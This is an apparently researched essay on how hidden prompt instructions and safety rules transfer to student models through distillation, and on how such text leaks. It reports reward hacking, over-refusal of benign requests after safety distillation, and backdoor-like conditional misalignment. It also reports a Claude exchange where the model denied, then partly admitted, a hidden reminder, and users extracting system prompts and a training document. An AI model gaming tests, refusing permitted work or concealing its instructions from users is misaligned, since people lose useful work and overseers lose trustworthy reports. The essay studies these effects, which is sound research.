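OpenAI used the same route on purpose in *Deliberative alignment* (2024). It added the safety rules for the relevant category to the system prompt, had a model reason and answer, then deleted the system prompt and trained on the rest. This is very close to distilling a triggered safety prompt with the reasoning traces included. Because the reasoning refers to the rules, the trained model learns their content as well as how to apply them. According to OpenAI, the model loses that knowledge when developers use written rules only to produce labels.

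The wording of a hidden instruction can also get into ordinary answers. One instruction that Kutasov and colleagues used describes the model as "deeply opposed to deception", and a response in the resulting data includes the line "I am explicitly opposed to deception". A student trained on that response learns from a close paraphrase of the instruction, even without a reasoning trace.

A student can also pick up traces of the teacher's context from the teacher's full probabilities. The students that Yang and colleagues trained began to cite a "reference solution" they had never seen, and cited it more often as training went on. Their teacher had the solution in its context, so it presumably gave some probability to phrases like that even where the text didn't contain them. A collector who has only sampled text gets such a phrase only if the teacher wrote it.

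Outputs that never mention an instruction can still reveal what it was about. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, told a model to love a particular animal and had it write number sequences. They proved that, in theory, no other prompt explains the data as well as the original. They then searched for the prompt that best predicted the numbers, and 18 of the 20 prompts they recovered named the right animal. From the cat data, for example, they recovered a description of an assistant "with a profound love for cats", which has the meaning of the original prompt but not its wording.

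The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data and a prompt that is always present, but a triggered prompt affects only some answers. The search was also designed to find a prompt, unlike ordinary fine-tuning. Still, deleting every answer that mentions the instruction would not reliably remove its influence.

### Why real students miss the average

The derivation assumes unlimited data, but a collector usually has one answer to each request, so the student can approach the average only by treating similar requests alike. If a topic has 20 sensitive requests, the refusal rate in the data will typically be about 8 percentage points away from the true 84%. Yang and colleagues point to a related problem, which is that each training example pulls the student towards the teacher's behaviour under one particular hidden text. These pulls cancel out on average, but not necessarily over a real training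 run, and Yang and colleagues blame them for the invisible reference solutions.

The average also doesn't measure how the student handles requests unlike those in the data. Many different students could match the teacher on the saved requests and disagree with it everywhere else, as the boxing experiment showed. Refusals may generalise especially badly because they often begin with the same stock phrase. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the refusal statement from the explanation that follows it, and finds that the statement contributes significantly to refusals of harmless requests. In the worked example, a student could learn to produce the stock phrase whenever it sees the word "bleach", and then refuse far more than 1.6% of harmless requests.

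A student sometimes fails to match its teacher even on the student's own training data. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, found this mostly in image classifiers, including students with the same architecture as their teacher, and identified optimisation as a key cause. Language models can have a similar problem. Hu and colleagues found that some datasets that had failed to pass the teacher's trait to a student did pass it on when they changed how the student trained, for instance by updating only its embedding matrix (the table that turns tokens into numbers).

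Finally, fine-tuning starts from a model that already has its own behaviours. A student that refused 80% of sensitive requests before fine-tuning could refuse 84% afterwards while having copied very little from the teacher. Unsafe behaviours persist too. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six students on safety reasoning from seven teachers, with the written policies removed from the data. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers. Their token probabilities had moved less from the original models' on those answers than on safe ones, which suggests that the unsafe behaviour predated the training. If a buyer has deleted the refusals, only these older behaviours and the 80 surviving answers shape how the student responds to a sensitive request.

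## Behaviour learned from a prompt the student never sees

Since 2021, developers have used a method called prompt distillation, or context distillation, to train a model to follow an instruction without seeing it. They generate outputs with the instruction in the model's context, then train on those outputs with the instruction removed. If it works, the trained model behaves as though the instruction were still there. Someone who buys saved answers that were generated under a hidden instruction and trains on them does the same thing by accident.

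### From a general prompt to safety prompts

Askell and colleagues introduced the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), mainly to save space. Their prompt of fourteen example conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant took up part of the model's limited context every time. Fine-tuning on the text of the prompt would have taught the model to expect similar text rather than to act on it. For example, a model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its context will predict 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list will not start by predicting 64.

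Instead, they trained a new model, p_θ, to match the original model, p₀, as it behaved with the prompt *C* in its context. The loss was

L(θ) = KL(p₀(*X* | *C*) ‖ p_θ(*X*)),

where *X* is text from a large corpus. This is an easier task than learning from a triggered prompt. The student gets the teacher's full probabilities, and the prompt is always present, so there is no trigger to work out.

The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many tests, but not all. Both produced less toxic text, by similar amounts in the larger models. People who compared the two preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, so distillation may have lost a little of the prompt's effect. None of the fourteen conversations in the prompt showed the assistant resisting a harmful request, yet the prompt still improved the models' scores on a test of harmlessness.

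Meta applied the method to safety in *Llama 2* (2023). The team put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of adversarial prompts, which are requests meant to draw out unsafe answers. They collected the model's answers, removed the instruction, and fine-tuned the same model on the prompts and answers.

They also tried a more targeted version that closely resembles a triggered safety prompt. Annotators had labelled the adversarial prompts by type of risk, so the added instruction could name the category and give the model a template for its answer. These tailored instructions raised safety scores more than general ones did. One prompt asked for a silly guide to convince someone that the moon landing was faked. The added instruction classed the question as "False Information / Disinformation" and told the model to refute the claim, add evidence and suggest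 further reading. The model declined, saying that this "goes against my programming rules", so training on that answer would teach a student to mention rules it has never seen.

The instructions also made some answers worse. When the model would have answered well without them, it tended to give them too much weight and raise vague, generic concerns. Distilling safety prompts on ordinary requests led to more false refusals, so the team used the method only on adversarial ones. They also scored each answer with a safety reward model, which predicts how safe people would judge an answer to be, and kept the new answer only if it scored higher than the original.

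An outside collector has only one version of each answer, so it could drop the worst-scoring answers but not replace them with the originals.

### Safety prompts in later work

Later developers extended this method to other languages and to reasoning models. *Aya Model* (2024) describes a multilingual assistant whose developers translated published harmful prompts and had a separate teacher refuse them under a safety instruction. They then trained the student on the refusals without the instruction. They wanted the student to learn when refusing is appropriate, as well as how to refuse.

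In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a reasoning model writes its own training data under an instruction to refuse. A guard model (a classifier for unsafe text) filters this data, and the reasoning model trains on what remains. The method assumes that the reasoning model already has some safety training for the instruction to bring out.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, replaced the fixed set of answers with answers the student generates during training. The student sees only the request. A frozen copy of the same model processes the request and the student's answer with an extra instruction in its context, and training moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the copy's. The instruction favours refusal when the request is harmful and helping when it is benign.

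They compared this method, called OPSA, with their own reproduction of ThinkSafe and with students trained on safe reasoning traces from a larger outside teacher. The requests for all three methods came from the same dataset. The figures below are averages over five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Harmful answers | Refusals of benign requests | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
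| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3 |
| Traces from a larger outside teacher | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8 |
| Own answers written under a refusal instruction (ThinkSafe) | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8 |
| Live supervision by an instructed copy (OPSA) | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9 |

Behaviour from a hidden safety instruction can transfer to a student. The ThinkSafe row is the most relevant to triggered prompts, because the model received the refusal instruction only for harmful requests, as it would if a perfect classifier triggered the instruction. Even so, the students did not fully learn to limit refusals to harmful requests, and they became much more likely to refuse benign ones. Most of the increase came from one set of benign prompts from a jailbreak dataset, where the average refusal rate rose from 0.3% to 17.7%.

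Fine-tuning in general could have caused some of that increase, since there was no control group trained on the models' own answers without the instruction. However, the outside teacher's students trained on requests from the same dataset and refused far fewer benign ones. Giving the copy a separate instruction for benign requests helped on average but not always. Qwen3-1.7B refused 20.8% of the prompts from the jailbreak dataset after OPSA, compared with 7.6% after ThinkSafe.

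The instruction mattered most at the start of an answer. In the smallest model, the gap between the instructed copy and the uninstructed model was largest in the first 10 tokens and faded after about the 30th. Words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here", showed some of the biggest differences. OPSA worked best against attacks that force an answer to begin as if the model had agreed. After training, none of these attacks succeeded on two of the five models. Attacks that kept rewording the request in response to feedback still succeeded 13% to 34% of the time.

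Training the student on requests from both sides of the boundary can reduce the false refusals. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) added pairs of requests on the same sensitive subject to the training data, one asking for a factual explanation and the other asking the model to persuade someone. This sharply cut false refusals near the boundary, while refusals of harmful requests stayed high.

Another approach is to distil the classifier along with the model. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) trains about 100 vectors, placed before the user's request, to make a model behave like the same model with a guard model attached. The guard classifies requests as safe or unsafe, so nobody has to label them. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) also uses a safety prompt, but the task is to classify whether statements violate safety standards,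 which tests classification more than safe answering.

### The asking-back experiment

In all of this work, the developer controls the instruction and wants the student to absorb it. *Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the situation of an outside collector. It describes a way for a company to check whether somebody has copied its model. The company gives the teacher a harmless habit through a hidden system prompt, then looks for that habit in suspected students.

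A hidden prompt instructed the teacher, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to answer in full and then add a follow-up question about the user's purpose or technical setting. The students were small pretrained models from three developers: Gemma-3-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Qwen3.5-0.8B. The researchers chose models without assistant training because an assistant might already add such questions. Each student trained on the teacher's answers to 3,009 requests, using parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Control students trained on answers the teacher wrote to the same requests without the instruction.

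In one condition, the teacher received the instruction with every request. In another, it received the instruction only with a fixed set of 582 requests, about 19% of the total. In a third, the instruction for those 582 requests called for an advisory remark within the answer, beginning with a phrase such as "Worth noting", instead of the question.

The researchers then gave the students 561 new requests from different datasets, with no system prompt. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, judged whether each answer showed the habit, and its verdicts agreed well with those of three human raters on a balanced sample. The student figures are averages over three training runs.

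| Model | Question, instruction always on | Question, instruction on for 19% | Remark, instruction on for 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90.9% | 17.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma student | 80.9% | 15.5% | 11.7% |
| OLMo student | 73.6% | 32.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen student | 41.1% | 16.0% | 7.4% |
| Control students | 0–1.7% | 0–1.7% | 1.5–1.8% |

Every student picked up the habit from an instruction it never saw. When the teacher always had the instruction, the students showed the habit at 45% to 89% of the teacher's rate. They didn't always apply it sensibly. When asked for the sum of 3 and 3, a Gemma student gave the answer and then asked how the user would use the calculation in their project.

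A Gemma student from the third condition answered the same question and added "Worth noting: this approach is optimal for calculating sums", followed by some nonsense about multiplication. Both "Worth noting" and "This approach is optimal for" were example phrases in the teacher's hidden instruction.

The 19% condition is a good test of the averaging result from the previous section. The researchers picked the 582 requests by ID number, so nothing in a request's content indicated whether the teacher had the instruction. The student should therefore show the habit at the teacher's average rate on every kind of request. Gemma and Qwen came close, at 15.5% and 16.0% against the teacher's 17.9%. OLMo asked questions almost twice as often as its teacher in all three runs. Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues suggest that OLMo's training may have concentrated too heavily on the marked answers, but they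 haven't tested this.

This experiment can't show whether a student would do better than the average when a classifier chooses the requests by their content.

When the instruction was always on, the Qwen student reached only about half of the Gemma student's rate. The teacher may matter as well as the student. In an earlier test, the same Qwen student learned from a larger Qwen model, and 99.6% of its answers ended in a question mark, compared with 5.1% for a control. That test used a single training run and only counted question marks, so the two results are not directly comparable.

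Rewording the requests also weakened the effect. When the researchers ran the requests through a paraphrasing program before the teacher answered, the rate at which the teacher asked questions fell from 90.9% to 60.4%. Students trained on those answers asked questions 18% to 55% of the time. Three runs of the same Gemma student ranged from 34% to 58%. In the 19% condition, the students' rates fell to between 2% and 9%. The researchers didn't test rewriting the teacher's answers, which would be the more obvious way to remove a stray question.

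Users seem unlikely to notice such an instruction. Twenty people chatted with the teacher while the instruction was active in 0%, 20% or 50% of its turns. Their average satisfaction changed by at most 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

A follow-up question is a marker, and is probably easier to learn than a safety behaviour. It fits on the end of almost any answer without changing the rest, and these students had no assistant training that might interfere. A safety instruction changes the content of the answer, and most students will already have some habits about when to refuse. The advisory remark is a little closer to a caution, because the teacher had to work it into the answer. At the same 19% density, students reached 39% to 69% of the teacher's rate for the remark, compared with 87% to 179% for the question.

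### Clean answers written under a bad prompt

A collector may delete every answer that shows the behaviour, as the buyer who removes all refusals does. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) found in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* that this doesn't always remove the prompt's influence.

Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A system prompt told the model it would be rewarded only if it passed the tests, even if that meant adding a special case for the incorrect one. Adding the special case is a form of reward hacking, which means satisfying a check without doing the task properly. The model hacked 28% of the time. The researchers then sampled ten solutions for each problem, selected the honest ones, filtered again and inspected the results by hand, which left 146 examples.

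The same model, fine-tuned on these examples without the system prompt, hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind, although it had trained only on honest solutions. When the system prompt stayed in the training input, the model hacked less often than before.

The student probably learned the behaviour from the reasoning traces in its training examples. The filter had removed hacking only from the solutions, so the traces still included reasoning about it. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the traces, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and pointed out that one test was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it considered using a conditional structure to get around the incorrect test, then decided to implement the correct logic.

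The researchers also considered subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through data with no visible connection to it, usually between closely related models. They trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 examples. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked a lot, hacked less. But every model hacked more after training without the prompt than after training with it. A purely subliminal effect would be unlikely to carry over to all of these models, so the text of the reasoning probably explains at least part of the result.

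This case still needs an experiment that trains on the solutions alone. A reader who suggested it expected the effect to mostly disappear, and Azarbal agreed that the test would be very informative. The result also comes from just one small coding dataset and a multiple-choice version of it.

If the same thing happens with safety prompts, a buyer who deletes refusals but keeps the reasoning traces could still end up with a more cautious student. None of these experiments tested that. The most similar method is one Azarbal calls recontextualization, which generates answers under prompts that discourage bad behaviour, then trains on them under prompts that are more tolerant of it, so that the good behaviour carries over to contexts that would allow worse.

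The researchers reported in their post that training on honest solutions with the prompt removed produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. Another reader objected that the ordinary training had kept the prompt in the input, which could have taught the model to hack only when told to.

### When the instruction stays in the input

Research on inoculation prompting supports that objection. In this technique, a developer who has to train a model on flawed data adds to the training input an instruction to produce the flaw, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.

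Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, rewrote the answers to a set of maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1, trained on these answers, learned both habits and showed them on unrelated requests. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left the answers unchanged, the model answered new requests in English, often still in capitals.

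Another dataset had half its answers in Spanish and half in French. A model trained on it without an instruction answered new requests in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the Spanish instruction was added to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered new requests in French. The instruction had in effect marked the Spanish answers as special cases.

A second group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), arrived at the same idea and name at about the same time. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions that hacked their tests, and added instructions asking for code that would pass only the given test. The model later hacked less than one trained without those instructions. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also solved more problems correctly than it had before training, even though every solution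 it had trained on was a hack. Unrelated instructions were much less effective.

### Why the difference between hiding and showing matters

Training on an answer changes a model more when the model gave that answer a low probability. Suppose a student would refuse a certain kind of request 10% of the time, or 90% of the time with a safety instruction in its input. Training it on a refusal gives a loss of −log₂ 0.1, or 3.3 bits, without the instruction and only 0.15 bits with it. If the student is simply choosing between refusing and answering, the push towards refusing is proportional to the probability it gives to answering. That probability is 0.9 without the instruction and 0.1 with it, so the push is nine times as strong when the instruction is hidden.

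Training also changes how the student responds to whatever is in its input. If the input contains only the request, the student learns to refuse similar requests by default. If it also contains the instruction, the student can learn to connect refusing with the instruction, and may refuse less without it. Tan and colleagues give a similar explanation of inoculation, saying that it makes a trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour in every context.

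If this is right, instructions with a stronger effect on the model should transfer more when hidden and inoculate better when shown, and the evidence mostly supports this. Fu and colleagues measured how often each hidden instruction turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. They trained three models with each of three instructions, whose rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In all three models, instructions with higher rates produced less harmful students. Chance alone would put three instructions in this order one time in six, but is less likely to do so in all three models.

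Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly a visible instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training, the better it tended to suppress that behaviour later, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. The technique can be sensitive to wording. An instruction to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct worked much better than one to "respond as if" it was. Some instructions are also weak because the model refuses to follow them. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the standard instructions often failed to bring out the bad behaviour, and asking the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

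One result doesn't fit the explanation that inoculation works by making hacked solutions less surprising. None of the instructions made the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model hack before training, probably because it had no practice following instructions. The hacked solutions should therefore have been just as surprising with the instruction as without it, yet inoculation still worked. The model may have learned during training to connect the instruction with hacking, in which case reduced surprise is only part of the explanation.

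That connection also survives training, so inoculation does not remove the behaviour completely. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which normally makes models behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Inoculated models passed the usual tests but misbehaved when given the inoculation prompt. Prompts with a similar form had the same effect, even some with the opposite meaning. Training on data from the model itself, or on data that included reasoning, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

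Tying bad behaviour to an invented word does not contain it any better. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried this with a new token, but every related cue it tested increased misbehaviour even when the token was absent. Researchers are now trying to fix this. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) puts the inoculation prompt back and trains the model to answer as it would without that prompt, and *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) aims to narrow the set of prompts that trigger the behaviour.

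A student can learn a condition that isn't an instruction, such as a topic it can see in the user's request. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

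A triggered safety prompt is partly visible to the student in the same way, because the student sees the kind of request that triggers it. A safety prompt for chemistry questions should therefore make the student cautious by default about chemistry but not about tax returns. The boundary is unlikely to be exact, since the ThinkSafe students refused many benign requests.

The student's caution could also depend on something less meaningful than a request's topic, such as its format. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but this rose to 25% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings. If the student's caution likewise depends on the format of the requests that the collector happened to send, a test that uses only ordinary chat messages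 could miss it.

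## Prompt text and deployment labels that reappear in students

A hidden instruction's wording can reach a student most directly when the teacher writes part of it in an answer or reasoning trace that someone saves. Users have reported Gemini and Claude doing this. It is much less certain that any released student has learned the text as a result.

### Teachers that write out their own instructions

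Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Within a day, a user of Cursor, a programming tool that runs models from several companies, found that Gemini's answers included reminders meant only for the model. Cursor had added these reminders to the model's context for Plan Mode, in which the model plans a change before making it. Cursor's staff replied to the bug report, *Gemini 3 Pro responses showing &lt;system_reminder&gt;*, confirming that internal instructions were "leaking" into visible responses and calling it a prompt engineering issue.

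Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar problem in Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Carlos01, in *[Bug] Gemini 3.1 Pro leaking raw _thought blocks*, described asking it how to start two ordinary programs and getting its raw reasoning, which began "CRITICAL INSTRUCTION 1" and went on to its rules for viewing and searching files. The model then repeated "Done" and similar phrases for hundreds of lines. In *Gemini 3.1 pro repeats the EXACT SAME "Prioritizing Specific Tools" paragragh*, other users complained that every reasoning trace restated the same paragraph about which tools to prefer.

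Another user sent "hello world" to a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro built for custom tools and got back thousands of tokens of tool instructions and sample conversations. The user couldn't tell whether the model was copying its prompt or reciting examples from its training.

All of this text was about tools, and a model may quote a safety instruction less often. Still, these reports make it plausible that half of a teacher's traces could mention a hidden instruction, as the earlier worked example assumed.

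The closest report about a safety instruction concerns Claude Opus 4.7. In *The First Rule of Ethics Reminders*, usize (2026) typed "How are you?" backwards to see whether odd-looking text would set off an automatic check. Claude's displayed reasoning included "The ethics reminder seems to have triggered automatically, but there's nothing harmful here." In the next turn, Claude said there was no such reminder. When usize sent it a screenshot of its own reasoning, it answered "Ah, got me!" and began describing its system prompt, while hinting that it had imagined the reminder. In later reasoning, Claude mentioned that users shouldn't be made aware of the reminder. When usize pointed this out, the chat ended, and similar tests on the account then went to an older model, Sonnet 4.

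Claude's denial could be honest, because the service may add the reminder for one turn and then remove it, leaving nothing in Claude's context when usize asked. The name doesn't prove that the service added anything either, because Anthropic's published prompt for Opus 4.7 lists an ethics_reminder, so the model sees the name in every chat. The remark about not telling users is more interesting because it matches the leaked text of the reminder, but a model could easily guess that a hidden reminder is supposed to stay hidden.

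usize tried a sensible control, which was to ask about a "reversed text reminder" that almost certainly doesn't exist. By then, however, the service was sending all such requests to Sonnet 4. The version of the post on the forum LessWrong, *The first rule of ethics reminders*, warns that the observations come from one account, without a controlled replication, and that Claude may have made the whole thing up.

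If the reminder was real, a record of that first exchange would contain a harmless greeting, a trace in which the model notes a reminder and dismisses it, and a normal reply. A student trained on many such records could learn to mention a reminder and then ignore it.

### The GLM-4.7 report

Something like this may have happened to GLM-4.7, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in December 2025. In March 2026 a commenter on Hacker News wrote that GLM-4.7 repeats the guardrail text injected into Gemini 3 Pro's prompts word for word, but never follows it. According to the commenter, Gemini itself only discusses snippets of this text in its hidden reasoning, while GLM-4.7 could reproduce all of it. The commenter concluded that Zhipu must have trained GLM-4.7 on a large number of Gemini's reasoning traces. If so, GLM-4.7 learned to repeat a safety instruction but did not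 learn to follow it.

This account comes from one commenter, who posted no transcripts and no copy of Gemini's text to compare with GLM's, and nobody appears to have published a replication. Two small points count in its favour. The commenter was generally sceptical about distillation claims and considered GLM-4.7 one of only two clear cases. When GLM-4.7 came out, another Hacker News user noticed that its reasoning had the bold sections and numbered lists of Gemini 3's raw traces, a style that user had seen in no other model. This similarity supports Gemini having been a teacher, but it isn't evidence about the guardrail text.

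A student can recite a text that its teacher only quoted in pieces. Suppose the instruction has ten sentences, and each of 250 traces quotes a random pair of neighbouring sentences. There are nine such pairs, so each appears about 28 times. A student that has learned which sentence follows which can write out all ten in order.

Filtering the training data could also explain why the student would ignore the text. In the earlier worked example, the buyer who deleted refusals and their traces kept about 29 traces that mentioned the instruction, all of which led to an answer. A student trained on those would learn that guardrail text comes just before helping. The commenter instead thought the student ignored the text because the traces came from a model that had learned to game its rewards.

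However, the report conflicts with *Issue*, the complaint on Google's developer forum. *Issue* says that Gemini 3 Pro blocked unsafe requests and that Google began adding a hidden safety prompt only with Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model came out in February 2026, about two months after GLM-4.7, so GLM-4.7 can't have learned anything from it. Both accounts could be true if Google blocked the clearest cases and added text to borderline ones, or if the API and the consumer app worked differently. But neither author supplied the records that would settle it.

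GLM-4.7 may also have been copying a prompt that was in its own input. Companies that host open models often add hidden text. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a survey of the names models give themselves, began with 238 models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. For 58 of them, no host passed a check for hidden text. The check sent a one-token message and tested whether the input token count was too high. An earlier survey, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, left out 25 models for the same reason. If a host had added guardrail text to GLM-4.7's input, the model could have repeated it just as Gemini repeated Cursor's reminders, though it would be strange for a host to choose Google's exact wording.

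A third possibility is that GLM-4.7 learned the text from the web. *Gemini 3 Pro*, an unverified page of leaked prompt text, has a section headed "Guardrail" and rules for refusing unsafe requests. This appears to be a fixed system prompt rather than one that a classifier switches on, so the commenter may have mistaken one for the other. Only about five weeks passed between the two releases, which makes learning from the web less likely. That is also little time to collect traces, but developers can add fine-tuning data much later than pretraining data.

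The model may also have invented the text. Models can produce plausible safety rules on request, and a claim that the text is "word for word" can't be verified without the original.

GLM-4.7's weights are public, so a simple experiment could rule out some of these explanations. A researcher could run the model on their own hardware, with only a risky request in the input, and do the same with the previous version, GLM-4.6. If only GLM-4.7 wrote the guardrail text, and wrote it the same way in many samples, a host's prompt could not be the cause, and the model would be unlikely to have invented the text. A match with text extracted from Gemini would then suggest that the guardrail text came from Gemini, though GLM-4.7 could still have learned it from the leaked web page.

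In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accused Zhipu of using similar methods with a different teacher. It said Zhipu collected reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8, then used Claude to clean them up for training GLM models. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in this cleaning step over ten days in June 2026. The accusation makes the commenter's theory more plausible, but the reported activity took place half a year after GLM-4.7 came out. Good cleaning would presumably also remove any quoted guardrail text, so a later GLM model could have learned from thousands of these traces without ever reciting that text.

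### Teaching a model to recall its rules

Developers who wanted their model to learn the rules provide much better evidence. OpenAI's deliberative alignment method trains a model on reasoning written with safety rules in the prompt. OpenAI started with a reasoning model that had no safety training, so the model couldn't have learned the rules from earlier safety training. A judge model that could read the rules scored the examples, and OpenAI kept only the good ones. A second stage used reinforcement learning, again with a judge that could read the rules. In this stage, the judge couldn't see the model's reasoning, because rewarding it directly might have encouraged deceptive reasoning.

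In one example from OpenAI's paper, a user sends a coded message asking how an adult website can take payments that the police can't trace. The trained model decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping with wrongdoing without having it in its input, and refuses.

A later experiment produced an even clearer marker. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used the same method to teach models a short set of principles against scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the user or developer didn't intend). In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. The principles had labels such as "AS1", which still appeared in the trained models' reasoning when the principles were no longer in the prompt. If "AS1" started appearing in the same way in the reasoning of a third party's model, it would be a strong sign that the model had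 been trained on these reasoning traces, because the label has no meaning outside that set of principles.

These models learned to follow the rules as well as recall them, whereas GLM-4.7 reportedly learned only to recite them. The difference could come from how the developers selected examples. OpenAI's judge kept examples in which the answer followed the rules, so the wording appeared together with the right behaviour. Someone who wants useful answers from a competitor's model is more likely to keep examples in which the teacher set the rules aside. One student could then learn to refuse when it quotes an instruction, while another could learn to quote the same instruction just as often without acting on it.

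### A training document recovered from Claude Opus 4.5

Text that a model learned in training can leak too. In late November 2025, Richard Weiss, an independent user, was trying to extract Claude Opus 4.5's system prompt when the model mentioned a section called "soul_overview". Weiss asked for that section repeatedly and got almost the same text each time. He then had several copies of the model continue the same passage and kept the wording that enough of them produced. This produced a document of more than 10,000 tokens about Claude's character, its priorities and the things it should never do.

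A few days later Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it, including with supervised learning. She said the extracted versions weren't always accurate but most were fairly faithful. Anthropic published a newer version of the document, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026.

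The evidence in this case is far stronger than in the GLM-4.7 report. A model that was making things up would be unlikely to produce the same 10,000 tokens twice, and the developer confirmed the source. Consistency is less convincing when the text is short because, as usize pointed out, asking the same question in the same way can produce the same hallucination every time.

The Opus 4.5 document leaked from the model trained on it, but a student of that model is unlikely to learn much of the document's wording from ordinary answers. Unlike an injected instruction, a training document isn't in the teacher's context while it writes, and the teacher has no reason to quote it when answering a question about a pasta recipe. The student could still learn the attitudes that the document encouraged.

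The text has also been on the public web since Weiss's post. Any model with newer pretraining data might recite parts of it without having been trained on Claude's answers, so reciting it is now poor evidence of distillation.

### Why a wrong name is weak evidence

Web text passed one model's wording to another before any of these cases. In December 2023 a user testing Grok, the chat model from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a refusal that cited OpenAI's use case policy. Some people took this as proof that xAI had copied OpenAI's model. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, replied that the web was full of ChatGPT's answers and that the company had accidentally picked some up when it collected training data. Grok had learned both the refusal and its stated reason, which made no sense for another company's product.

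*Some models don’t identify with their official name* reports that 36 of 102 models identified themselves as a different model at least once. DeepSeek V3 said it was ChatGPT and wrote "As ChatGPT, I should respond accordingly" in its reasoning. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Claude when the user had only said "hi".

In the larger survey, 190 models answered eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages. The survey sampled each question five times, without a system prompt. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. Claude models variously claimed to be Qwen and DeepSeek, and Claude Opus 4.8 made the mistake only in Chinese. Anthropic probably did not distill all of the models whose names Claude has used. A more natural explanation is that much of the Chinese web text in which an assistant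 introduces itself comes from Chinese models.

The way a company runs a model also affects how often the model gives a wrong name. Opus 4.8 did so significantly more often through Google's cloud service than through Anthropic's own API. A difference of a few percentage points between two models is therefore weak evidence of how their developers trained them.

A wrong name is more informative when a model gives it consistently. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but it used more than a dozen names, and the most common made up less than half of the total. This suggests that it has no settled identity. By contrast, when Kimi K2 and its successors K2-0905 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude about 95% to 100% of the time. The instruction-tuned OLMo models gave ChatGPT as their wrong name just as consistently. OLMo is a useful comparison because its developer publishes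 the training data, which include many answers written by OpenAI's models. So at least one family that consistently gives the same wrong name is known to have been trained on output from the company behind that name.

Even so, a name may not come from the teacher's answers. Hacker News commenters point out that people who distil a model send it useful tasks, have little reason to ask who it is, and can easily replace "Claude" with "Kimi" throughout a dataset. On this view, a leftover name is more likely to come from web text than from distillation. But a collector with millions of coding sessions might not search them for names, and a simple replacement could miss names inside code or logs.

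### Kimi K3 and Claude's deployment labels

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, drew the most attention. On 17 July, researchers asked it ten times who it was, with an empty system prompt. It said Kimi six times and Claude four times. When they repeated the test through the same service on 20 July, it said Kimi all ten times, and none of the 40 answers they collected that day under four conditions named Claude. If the model had still been answering Claude 40% of the time, the chance of ten Kimi answers in a row would have been about 0.6%. Something had probably changed in those three days, and the researchers suspected a fix on Moonshot's servers.

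Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, ran a separate probe with comparison models. K3 called itself Claude in 7 of 48 answers (15%), while a Qwen model and a GPT model never did so in 48 answers each. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the answers were independent, but most of the seven came from one phrasing of the question, so the result may reflect that phrasing more than K3's general behavior.

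K3's hidden reasoning about which companies not to name as its creator mentioned OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic. Many open models used to identify themselves as ChatGPT, and developers now train them not to. K3 may therefore have been trained on as much text from OpenAI's models as from Claude, and trained more heavily not to reveal it.

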